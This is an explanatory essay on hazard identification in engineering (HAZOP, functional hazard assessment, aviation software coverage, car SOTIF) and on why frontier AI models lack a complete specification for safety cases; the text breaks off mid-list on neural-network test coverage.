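# Identifying hazards from design intent and from the discovered capabilities of trained models

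## Hazards, and the claim that none has been missed

Hazard identification is the step in safety work in which people find and describe what could cause harm, before anyone estimates how likely or serious the harm would be. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long practised it, and developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) now practise a version of it. Both groups rely on a completeness claim, which is the claim that the search missed no hazard that matters, and they have no way to test it outright.

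### Hazard, hazardous event and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. In it, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) advise writers of technical standards on how to deal with safety. The Guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

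In a garden pond, the water is the hazard, and a toddler falling in is the hazardous event. The risk combines the chance that a child is harmed there with how bad the harm would be. ISO/IEC breaks that chance down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A fence and an adult within earshot therefore lower the risk, although the hazard remains.

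The same terms apply to a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about their prescriptions. A wrong dose in one of its answers is a hazard, and a patient taking that dose is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose, how many patients act on it without asking a pharmacist, and how toxic the drug is.

The definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" is broad. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the electrotechnical commission's online dictionary, lists cutting, crushing and drowning hazards among its examples, and OPSS, the British government's product safety office, counts substances, premises and activities as well as products. This breadth causes practical problems. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, gives the example of a bug that makes software display the wrong medicine, which the patient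 takes and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine are all potential sources of harm, and companies lose time arguing over which of them is the hazard. One solution the consultancy describes is to use the word only for the last link in the chain before the patient is exposed to danger, here the wrong medicine, and to call the bug a root cause. People need a convention like this before they can count hazards, let alone claim to have found them all.

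ISO 31000, a general management standard for organisations, defines "risk" more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a lucky opportunity also counts as a risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because that guide deals with harm to people, and "risk" has that narrower sense here.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

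People who assess AI models treat capabilities as one possible source of harm. A capability is something a model can be brought to do, whether or not anyone intended it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account as a reference point. On that account, a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A locksmith has the capability to open a stranger's front door even if she never does so. A model has the capability to find exploitable flaws in software if it reliably finds them when it makes a full attempt. Getting a full attempt out of a model takes skilled work, called elicitation.

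A propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to bring the behaviour out. Two locksmiths can be equally skilled with locks even if one always asks for proof of address and the other seldom does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model's tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present invented material as fact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, so it keeps producing unfair or wasteful allocations even though it could produce the best one.

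Propensities also have to be measured differently. Greater capability raises the chance of success on a task, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one settles for the $10. Only a system whose risk aversion falls within a certain range takes the even chance of $30, which is the best bet. Testers can therefore look for the maximum when measuring a capability, but for a propensity they have to establish where the model sits in ordinary use, and the result may shift with the situation.

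An affordance is something a deployment gives the model access to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances slightly more broadly, as the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can affect the world. A locksmith's affordances include the picks in her van and the pass that lets her into the building. A model's might include an internet connection, permission to run code, or the means to send instructions to other AI systems. Affordances partly determine how close a model comes to the limit of its capabilities in a given setting.

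### When a capability becomes a hazard

A capability becomes a hazard only in combination with a user, a setting and a path that leads to harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, bases its argument about cyber risk on such combinations, which it calls risk models. Each consists of a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. One example is a criminal gang using a model to write an attack on a hospital's patient records. The same capability is not a hazard when the hospital's own security staff use it to find and fix the flaw that the attack would exploit. Much of the AI literature calls a path to harm a threat model, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats as roughly equivalent to a hazardous event in Guide 51.

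Not everyone draws the line in the same place. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as possible sources of systemic risk. It defines a source as a factor that might give rise to such risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Guide 51's definition is also broad enough to include a bare capability. The narrower usage is still more helpful, because a developer who knows only that a model can write attack code doesn't yet know whom to keep out, what to monitor or how bad the outcome could be.

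A list of hazards can be incomplete because nobody has discovered one of the model's capabilities, or because nobody has thought of how a known capability could lead to harm. An adequate list can also become out of date without any change to the model, for example if someone connects the model to a payment system.

### What a safety case rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it later spread to offshore energy, defence and transport. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace its appeal to a string of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that fixed design rules gave developers too little reason to examine the safety of their whole system. Under a safety case,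 the developer has to argue that the system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until that argument is convincing.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch each part for an imaginary frontier model. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument, called an inability argument, is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such harm, even if it attempted to. The evidence consists of test results and reports from red teams (people whose job is to attack or misuse the system before real adversaries do). The scope covers, among other things, who may use the model and how much later improvement the argument allows for. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

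Everything in this structure depends on the list of hazards. Guide 51 calls for identifying each hazard, estimating and evaluating its risk, and then reducing the risk until it is tolerable, so a hazard missed at the start never reaches the later steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, follows a similar order. The developer names the risk models, derives from them proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, and then runs the tests. A hazard missing from the list gets no proxy task, no evidence and no safeguard of its own. A safeguard chosen for another hazard may happen to cover it, but nobody can count on that in advance.

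Feakins and colleagues give a small worked case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this goal by arguing that developers have controlled two hazardous events, one concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other concerning a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They offer these as examples and don't claim that the list is exhaustive. For the top goal to follow in a real case with the same structure, the case would need one more premise, that no other event could cause a catastrophe.

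In terms of probability, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most

P(listed hazards) + P(unlisted hazards).

Tests and safeguards are aimed at the listed hazards. Suppose they reduce the risk from those hazards to one in a hundred million, well inside the objective in the sketch. If an unlisted hazard contributes one in a million, the system misses its objective by a factor of ten, but the safety case looks as good as before. Buhl and colleagues report a long-standing criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They also report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. An incomplete list of hazards is one way for false assurance to arise unnoticed. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means protection from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause harm, and the public is mistaken to take it as protection from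 all hazards.

### Arguing from the search

Checking a list of hazards for gaps would require a complete list to compare it with, and no such list exists. An accident can prove a list incomplete, and so can a second team that finds a hazard the first team missed. A year without accidents is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, and a second team that finds nothing new may have missed the same hazards.

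There is not even agreement on what a complete list for a frontier model would contain. Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events a developer ought to identify, and point out that some writers count only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That threshold excludes the psychological harm a model can do by flattering its users, which a broader one would clearly include. The European Commission's chapter sets a minimum of four risks that companies signing the code must always assess: weapons of the kinds just mentioned, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. To identify any others, signatories must compile a list of candidate risks from sources such as incident reports and information about similar models, analyse each candidate, and decide which ones the model poses.

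A company that follows such a procedure can show that it did so. Engineers generally do the same when they have no complete list of hazards to check against. They describe the method, the people, the hours and the review, and infer from these that the result can be trusted. This is a process-based argument, and the facts that support it are process evidence. Product evidence comes from the thing itself, such as a pressure vessel holding at a load above its working limit or a model failing every hacking task in a test. Several items in the Commission's chapter are plainly process evidence. For example, evaluators might hold a relevant doctorate or have three years' experience, and at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks. These details describe the search for hazards and give no information about the model.

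However, some test results can't be interpreted without knowing how the test was run. If a red team breaks through a model's safeguards, the break is product evidence, and the attackers' expertise hardly matters. If the red team fails, the value of that result depends on who they were, how long they had and whether they had reason to try hard. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* applies this condition to negative evidence in general, which it trusts only with a positive argument that the search was reliable. A claim that no hazard has been missed is negative evidence, since it amounts to a report that people looked and found nothing more.

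Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must end in a claim about outcomes, that the system is safe enough, and that having tested with the best techniques is no substitute. Feakins and colleagues put more weight on process. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions taken throughout development, that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument, and that a developer who relies on finding nothing wrong just before release has too little evidence. The positions are compatible, because the first concerns the conclusion of a safety case and the second concerns the support for it. The evidence in Buhl and colleagues' own sketch includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, with its methodology and external verification. But Feakins and colleagues mainly have in mind the process that built the system, and a careful record of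 that process is most useful where the builders decided what the system would do.

Conventional engineers begin the search for hazards with a specification, a written account of what the system and its parts are meant to do and within what limits, and ask how each part might depart from it. The developer of a frontier model begins with the trained model and learns what it can do by testing it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI risk standards date from the time of narrow systems. The procedures they survey start by making the system's intended use explicit, which is much easier for a braking system than for a model that will attempt nearly anything a user types. Yet both searches end with much the same claim, that competent people looked carefully with sound methods and so no important hazard remains. The question is whether that claim deserves the same trust when the search began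 from a trained model as when it began from a specification, and how much a safety argument can still establish if it does not.

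## Deriving hazards from a specification

Chemical engineers and aircraft makers use different methods to derive hazards from a specification, but both can claim to have found every hazard only if the specification meets the same conditions.

### One pipe, 28 combinations

Chemical engineers commonly use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. IEC's international guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), defines design intent as the range of behaviour that a designer wants or specifies so that an item meets its requirements. A deviation is any departure from that intent. A team of specialists, led by someone trained in the method, divides the plant into parts small enough that it can state the intent of each one adequately, using smaller parts where the risk is likely to be high. The team then looks for deviations in each part, along with their causes and consequences.

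Suppose the part is a pipe that feeds a reactor. The intent is for a pump to move a solution containing 30% chemical A and a little stabiliser from a storage tank to the reactor at 50 litres a minute, 20 °C and 4 bar while the reactor runs. In the reactor, A reacts with chemical B and gives off heat, which a cooling jacket carries away. The reactor runs at 3 bar. The storage tank has no cooling, and its walls are too thin to hold much pressure.

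The team picks out four parameters, the aspects of the process that the intent fixes: flow, temperature, pressure and composition. It then combines each parameter with seven guidewords, which name types of deviation. The table uses the basic set of guidewords from *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a note by the process-safety consultancy Primatech. A dash marks a combination that the team discards.

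| Guideword | Flow | Temperature | Pressure | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (nothing intended happens) | no flow | – | – | – |
| More (too much of a quantity) | too fast | too hot | too high | too much A |
| Less (too little of a quantity) | too slow | too cold | too low | too little A |
| As well as (something extra happens) | liquid reacts as it flows | – | – | contamination |
| Part of (only some of the intent happens) | – | – | – | stabiliser missing |
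| Reverse (the opposite happens) | backflow | – | vacuum | – |
| Other than (something else happens instead) | liquid goes to another vessel | – | – | wrong chemical |

Four parameters and seven guidewords give 28 combinations, of which this team keeps 16. Some of the other 12 are meaningless, such as "no temperature" (Primatech's example). Others repeat an existing entry, such as "no pressure", which is the extreme case of low pressure. Some useful combinations need interpreting. For "as well as flow", the team has to ask what else could happen while the liquid is flowing, such as a reaction that blocks the pipe. Two competent teams could fill in the table differently. For example, Primatech treats the ratio of materials as a separate parameter, so a strict team would put "too much A" under a fifth heading.

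For the backflow entry, the team asks how liquid could travel from the reactor to the tank. If the pump motor burned out, pressure in the reactor would push its contents back up the pipe. A check valve, which lets liquid through in only one direction, should prevent this, but grit could have jammed it open. The mixture reaching the tank would contain B, which would start to react with several tonnes of A, and nothing there would carry the heat away. The tank would burst and scald or poison anyone nearby. The team records the deviation, its causes, the consequence, and the check valve as the existing safeguard. It might also recommend a second valve that closes whenever the pump stops, although IEC regards finding solutions as secondary to the study and leaves them for the designers to consider.

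The team finds the bursting tank, which the stated intent doesn't mention, because the word "reverse" makes someone picture the liquid flowing the wrong way. The team repeats the exercise for the other 15 deviations, then moves on to the next part of the plant. Each deviation may have several causes. In Primatech's example, one cause of "no flow" is a check valve installed backwards, and an empty tank or a closed valve would be others. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor describes a HAZOP of a single oil-refinery unit that took 12 days and listed 688 causes across 22 parts.

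### Functional hazard assessment

Aircraft makers can identify hazards before they have any pipes or circuits to examine, because they start from functions. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do. For each function, they ask what happens if it is lost, if it works wrongly, and if it operates when it shouldn't. The answers are called failure conditions. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum on approving aircraft systems, gives the aviation regulators' definition of a failure condition as one that affects the aircraft or the people in it and that failures or errors cause or help to cause, taking into account the phase of flight and any adverse circumstances.

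An aircraft's wheel brakes perform the function "slow the aircraft on the ground". If this function is lost during landing, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. If it malfunctions and brakes harder on one side, the aircraft may swerve off the edge. If it activates unintentionally during the take-off run, the aircraft may never reach flying speed. The phase of flight matters because unwanted braking does little harm to a parked aircraft. The crew's knowledge also matters, because pilots who learn in the air that their brakes have failed can divert to a longer runway and have fire engines waiting. Engineers therefore treat loss with a warning and loss without one as separate conditions.

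Engineers next classify each condition by its worst credible effect, on a scale from catastrophic to no effect on safety. The classification determines the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously they must develop and check the equipment behind the function. The assessment also adds to the specification. For example, once the team has listed unwanted braking during take-off, it can require the automatic brakes to stay off until the aircraft has landed. Holloway's definition of safety assessment includes defining additional intended behaviours like this one, so the specification grows as people find hazards in earlier versions.

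### Four premises behind the claim

A team that has worked through every part of a plant, or every function of an aircraft, will want to conclude that no important hazard remains. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. People have written down the intent.
2. The written intent covers everything they want from the system, including what it must not do.
3. The set of deviations is exhaustive relative to that intent.
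4. The built system does nothing beyond the intent.

The claim needs all four premises. Three of them each cover one way the finished system could cause harm. The system could fail to do what the intent describes, or do it badly, and an exhaustive set of deviations includes that failure. It could do something outside the intent, which the last premise rules out. Or it could cause harm while doing exactly what the intent describes, in which case the intent is incomplete, because people also wanted the system not to hurt anyone in this way. The remaining premise, that the intent is written down, is needed because otherwise different members of the team will check the system against different ideas of it.

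It is hard to write the intent down completely. Primatech's *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies* says no universal standard exists for what a process's design intent must include, and warns that teams often take their parameters from a checklist and probably miss scenarios as a result. The intent for the feed pipe includes a rate, a temperature and a pressure, but doesn't specify whether B must be in the reactor before A arrives. IEC's guide has extra guidewords for timing and sequence, but a team is unlikely to apply them to an order of events that nobody has stated. Software has the same problem. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most software-related losses come from requirements errors, and that the software involved typically did exactly what its developers intended.

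The premise about deviations has better support. Primatech claims that a team can generate any conceivable deviation from the intent by applying a standard guideword to a parameter. For a single aircraft function, this is close to a matter of logic, because loss, malfunction and unwanted activity cover every way the function can go wrong. When people want the function, the system can fail to provide it (loss) or provide it incorrectly (malfunction). When they do not want it, the system can go wrong only by providing it (unwanted activity).

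Even with a complete set of headings, a team may not think of everything that belongs under them. The entry "too fast" in the table doesn't show what could speed up the pump. IEC describes deviations as triggers for the team's imagination, and Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, attributes omissions in HAZOP partly to a search that is more like a heuristic than an algorithm. Combinations of deviations are also hard to cover. The 16 deviations in the feed pipe make 120 possible pairs, and a power cut can produce deviations in many parts of a plant at once. To catch such events, Primatech recommends adding "global nodes", extra study items that stand for the whole process.

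Even a plant made of pipes and steel vessels can behave in ways nobody planned, so the premise that a system does nothing beyond its intent can fail there too. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. As Leveson recounts, the operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Scientists had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had tested them again. The liquid reacted with them, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The automatic protection system worked as designed throughout, and by closing the gas outlet it raised the pressure further.

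### Looking for code that nobody asked for

Software can do things its designers didn't intend more easily than a pipe can, since a few lines left over from an early version may give a program an extra function with no outward sign. Aviation has developed two checks for this, and DO-178C, the main guidance document for airborne software, makes them part of the development process.

One check is tracing. Developers refine the requirements in tiers, from what the software as a whole must do, through detailed requirements for each piece, down to the source code. They record which items in each tier implement which items in the tier above. Reading the record downwards shows whether every requirement has code that implements it, and reading it upwards reveals any code that serves no requirement. Holloway explains that developers verify each tier against the one above because, except in unrealistically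 simple cases, nobody has a trustworthy way to check the finished code directly against the top-level intent.

The other check is structural coverage analysis, in which testers run tests written from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. Suppose an aircraft's brake controller still contains a routine, once useful on the test bench, that releases the brakes when a technician sends a certain command. No requirement mentions the command, so no requirements-based test sends it, and the analysis shows that the routine never ran. Engineers then have to explain why. They may have overlooked a test for an existing requirement, or the code may meet a real need that nobody wrote down, in which case they have to add the requirement and assess it for safety. If the code serves no purpose, they remove it. If it is there for another version of the aircraft, they have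 to show that it cannot become active by accident in this one.

Leftover code is harder to find when it is part of a condition. Suppose the requirement is that the brakes come on when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system, but the code also checks that a bench-test switch is off. The tests leave the switch off because no requirement mentions it, yet they can still run every statement and make every decision come out both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C therefore requires stricter coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. No test shows this for the switch, so the coverage analysis reveals the extra check.

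Even the strictest measure samples only a small part of what the software could do. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy the measure. Full coverage shows that the tests reached all of the code, not that the code behaves well on every input or in every order of events. Coverage analysis also can't find a missing function, because there is no code to measure. Both checks assume that people wrote the code piece by piece to meet requirements they could identify, which is not how a trained model gets its abilities.

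### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, brought specialists together to look for a small set of properties that would be sufficient for approving equipment for use on an aircraft. They arrived at three, which they call the Overarching Properties. Holloway gives them as follows:

- **Intent:** The defined intended behaviour captures the desired behaviour accurately and leaves none of it out.
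- **Correctness:** The implementation, meaning the finished product, does what the defined intended behaviour requires, in every normal and abnormal condition that people know it may meet.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints of everyone with both a stake in the product and the authority to influence its design, plus whatever the safety assessment and the regulations add. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, typically a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Daw and Holloway stress in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the properties restate old principles of aviation safety in a form applicable to new kinds of equipment.

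Intent corresponds to the premises that people have written down what they want and that the record leaves nothing out. No one can demonstrate any of the three properties without a written record. The record's completeness depends partly on stakeholders knowing enough to express what they want, and applicants need only state this as an assumption. Holloway explains that aviation has long inferred this competence from people's success in following guidelines and regulations. This process-based argument supports the part of the specification that is hardest to check.

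Innocuity is a looser version of the premise that the system does nothing beyond its intent, because it allows harmless extra functions. Holloway gives two reasons for allowing them. Manufacturers often reuse components that do more than the new product needs. Developers also make choices that create new requirements, such as how often a program should read a sensor, and safety staff have to check that these cause no trouble. A manufacturer can't examine the extra parts in isolation, because an unneeded function might interfere with a needed one, so the safety assessment has to address the whole implementation.

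Correctness matches none of the four premises. It concerns whether the product does what its makers intended, and so how likely the listed deviations are to arise from mistakes in building it. Conversely, no property guarantees that the list of deviations is complete. Applicants must define the failure conditions and keep a record of the safety assessment, but the properties do not cover the quality of that assessment. A manufacturer could therefore demonstrate all three properties and still miss a hazard that the assessment missed.

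Holloway acknowledges that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. Since 2016 their supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still ought to be refused approval, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway calls this evidence suggestive, and adds that current approval methods haven't been proved sufficient in the abstract either, though they have a long and impressive safety record. Later trials have included some trained systems, among them a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. According to Daw and Holloway, its assessors established Innocuity but couldn't fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they doubted how well the data represented real conditions.

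### What specification-based studies have missed

Researchers have occasionally checked these methods against real incidents to measure how much they miss. For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified if analysts had applied them across the whole plant. The overall score was 0.55, so the methods would have missed nearly half the factors. The methods did best on physical equipment (0.66), worse on human actions (0.49) and worst on management and information (0.33). They had most trouble with maintenance errors, operators' misreadings of the state of the process, and design errors. These figures are judgements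 about hypothetical studies, and they pool all four methods, so they are not a miss rate for HAZOP alone. They also count only factors behind events that happened, which may be harder or easier to foresee than hazards in general.

Leveson reports a more recent comparison, based on a real HAZOP of a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team carried out the HAZOP before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because nobody had specified that a valve supplying seal gas should close when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down. Another team, which also knew nothing of the fire, analysed the same design with STPA, a method that examines how people and automatic controllers direct a process and how their commands could become unsafe. This team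 found the missing requirement with less than half the people and in less than half the time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson originated STPA, so it can't show how often STPA would do better. But it does show that experts can follow the HAZOP procedure and still miss a hazard because of a gap in the specification. They can apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "other than" to the closing of a valve only if somebody has first written down that the valve should close.

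## Why a trained model has no complete specification

The engineers at the fertiliser plant could have filled the gap in their specification with one more line. A model's developer also writes down a great deal before work begins, but adding to those documents would not produce a list of what the finished model can do.

### What a developer specifies

The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, specifies four main things. One is the architecture, the arrangement of the model's artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights. A model with the same architecture can learn to translate French or write software, depending on its training data.

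The training data are mostly text and code, more than any team could read. They include examples of almost every activity people write about, but nobody can tell by inspecting the data which of those activities the model will learn.

The training objective is a number that the training process tries to make smaller. In the first stage, the model works through a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is

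−log p(the token that actually came next).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50% and 0.11 if it gave it 90%. Anything that improves the predictions lowers the average loss. Grammar, arithmetic and some grasp of how attackers break into web servers all help because the data contain texts about them, though none of them appears in the loss formula.

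Developers use the reward in a later stage of training, when they score the model's answers and adjust its weights to raise the score. They might reward the model for repairing a faulty program so that it passes its tests. This reward defines success at repairing software, but it doesn't specify what else the model can do once it is good at finding faults. Many developers also write a document describing how they want the model to behave, but it doesn't list the model's abilities.

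### From requirements to examples

Rob Ashmore of Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, works through an example of conventional development in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). An aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow it down, should be available only on the ground. Programmers can't write code for "on the ground" until engineers have broken the phrase down. The engineers might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each main undercarriage leg and require a signal from both. Because a switch can be damaged, they might also accept one signal if the wheel on that side is spinning fast enough. They then have to allow for crosswinds, which can make the aircraft land on one leg, and rain, which can make a wheel slide without spinning.

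This is laborious, but every step produces a written requirement that someone can check. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe calls the end product an actionable specification. It states that if condition ψ holds when the program starts, condition φ will hold when it finishes. Goodloe points out that engineers can also tell from a precise φ what counts as undesired behaviour.

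Suppose a team trains a small neural network to report "on the ground" from recordings of sensor signals. People have still specified the function in a single sentence, but the recordings replace the detailed requirements about switches, crosswinds and rain. Ashmore recommends thinking through those cases anyway, and asking how the training data represent each one and how the tests address it. He concedes that these questions can be hard to answer with confidence, since collecting data on some failures may be difficult or even unethical. If nobody thinks of wet runways, the data may include no recordings from them, and that gap is harder to notice than a line missing from a document.

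*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an experiment at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, with a network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one version on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon. Separate monitoring software had to step in to keep the aircraft safe. A person writing a specification might never think to require that the network work at any time of day, and the morning images did not supply that requirement.

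Some learned components avoid this problem. Goodloe cites a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Engineers know how to build one by conventional means, so they can define the right answer and test the network against it. He recommends concentrating on such applications. The difficult cases are those where people turned to machine learning because they couldn't write the specification. For example, a developer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs and still be unable to specify what counts as a hummingbird.

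### Known function, unknown road

The car industry's standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), which covers cars that have no fault and still do something dangerous. "Intended functionality" means the functionality that the developer specified. The industry's older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, which it defines as failures or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) observe that this older approach implicitly treats a system that perfectly implements its design intent as safe.

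ISO attributes such behaviour to two kinds of shortcoming. The specification may be inadequate, for example because it omits an uncommon road sign, or the equipment may not perform well enough, for example because a sensor's range is too short. Either shortcoming can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO notes that these problems are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

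The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether they are known. Engineers can examine the known hazardous scenarios one at a time and modify the car until the risk is acceptable, but they can't do this for the unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the manufacturer must instead use statistical testing to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion. The criterion might be an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, and testers might then aim for a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The tests have to represent the range of real traffic. One way to look for new scenarios is to vary the details of known ones, systematically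 or at random.

This procedure depends on knowing what the system does. An automated car steers, accelerates, brakes and signals, and it causes harm mostly by doing one of these at the wrong moment. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. It tracked the front half of the bus and drove into the back half, which it had ignored. Engineers might never have listed that scenario, but any test driver would have recognised the crash as a failure. Engineers can also sample scenarios from real driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, want to estimate how often each scenario occurs by collecting data from customers' cars.

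The specification for a self-driving car can fall short in ways that more driving may not reveal. Koopman and Widen criticise the presumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before cars go on the road. In San Francisco, emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Many such incidents involve no crash, and a robotaxi that stops when it meets a situation it can't handle may be doing what its designers wanted. In another case, a company deliberately programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and later had to recall it.

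The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. That is reasonable for cars, which have a separate security standard, but deliberate abuse accounts for many of the hazards that developers of frontier models worry about most.

### When the function itself is unknown

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list its functions the way a carmaker can list a car's. A purpose such as "answer whatever users ask" doesn't specify particular functions. The model may be able to summarise a contract, suggest a recipe, imitate a politician or find a weakness in a hospital's network. Nobody wrote requirements for each of these abilities, and some may surprise the people who trained it.

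The three cases compare as follows.

| | Conventional software | Narrow learned component | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Brake controller | Network that detects vehicles ahead | Model that answers questions and writes code |
| Statement of the function | Written in detail | Written in outline | A broad purpose, with no list of functions |
| Detailed requirements | Written, and linked to code | Examples in the training data | None for most functions |
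| Main unknown | Requirements that people forgot | Circumstances that trigger a wrong output | Which functions the model has, and what triggers them |

A carmaker's sampling strategy doesn't transfer easily to the last column. If a detector fails in heavy rain, a test fleet that drives far enough in representative weather will eventually encounter it. But a tester could read a million ordinary conversations without learning that a model can write working attack code, because nobody in the sample asked for any. The few people who would ask are trying deliberately, perhaps with tools and persistence that ordinary users lack. Testers would have to think of the capability and look for it, or find it by chance.

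A narrow component also has few possible unexpected functions. A network that outputs a position and a label for each vehicle can report a truck that isn't there, but it can't do an unrelated task such as writing an email. Engineers can reason about how every possible output would affect the car. A language model outputs text, and if someone connects the model to a computer, that text can be a command to do almost anything the computer permits.

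### Why running every neuron reveals so little

Checking which code the tests have run helps developers of airborne software find unintended functions. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that this works because unintended behaviour in conventional software comes from an identifiable feature, such as certain lines of code. In a learned system, unintended behaviour may emerge from the data instead.

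The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single input will run nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on its weights. Cofer (2020) notes that nothing in the source code of a learned component traces back to design intent, so engineers learn almost nothing from checking which lines ran.

Researchers therefore tried measuring neuron coverage. In a common design, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A set of tests achieves full neuron coverage if every neuron has a positive sum on at least one test. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can achieve full coverage.

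A toy example shows why this proves little. Suppose a network decides whether a car should brake for an obstacle. One neuron outputs 1 in rain and another outputs 1 in the dark; otherwise each outputs 0. The car brakes if the score is positive, where

score = 1 − 0.6 × rain − 0.6 × dark.

Testers try a rainy day and a dry night. The score is 0.4 both times and the car brakes. Each neuron has been active once, so neuron coverage is 100%. On a rainy night, the score is −0.2 and the car does not brake. If a programmer had written the same flaw as a rule, "if it is raining and dark, do not brake", neither test would have run that line. In the network, the flaw comes from the sum of two weights that the tests have already used.

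Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, list what makes coverage informative for conventional software:

- The requirements are complete.
- Engineers can break them down until programmers can code from them.
- Behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code.
- Engineers can measure coverage efficiently.

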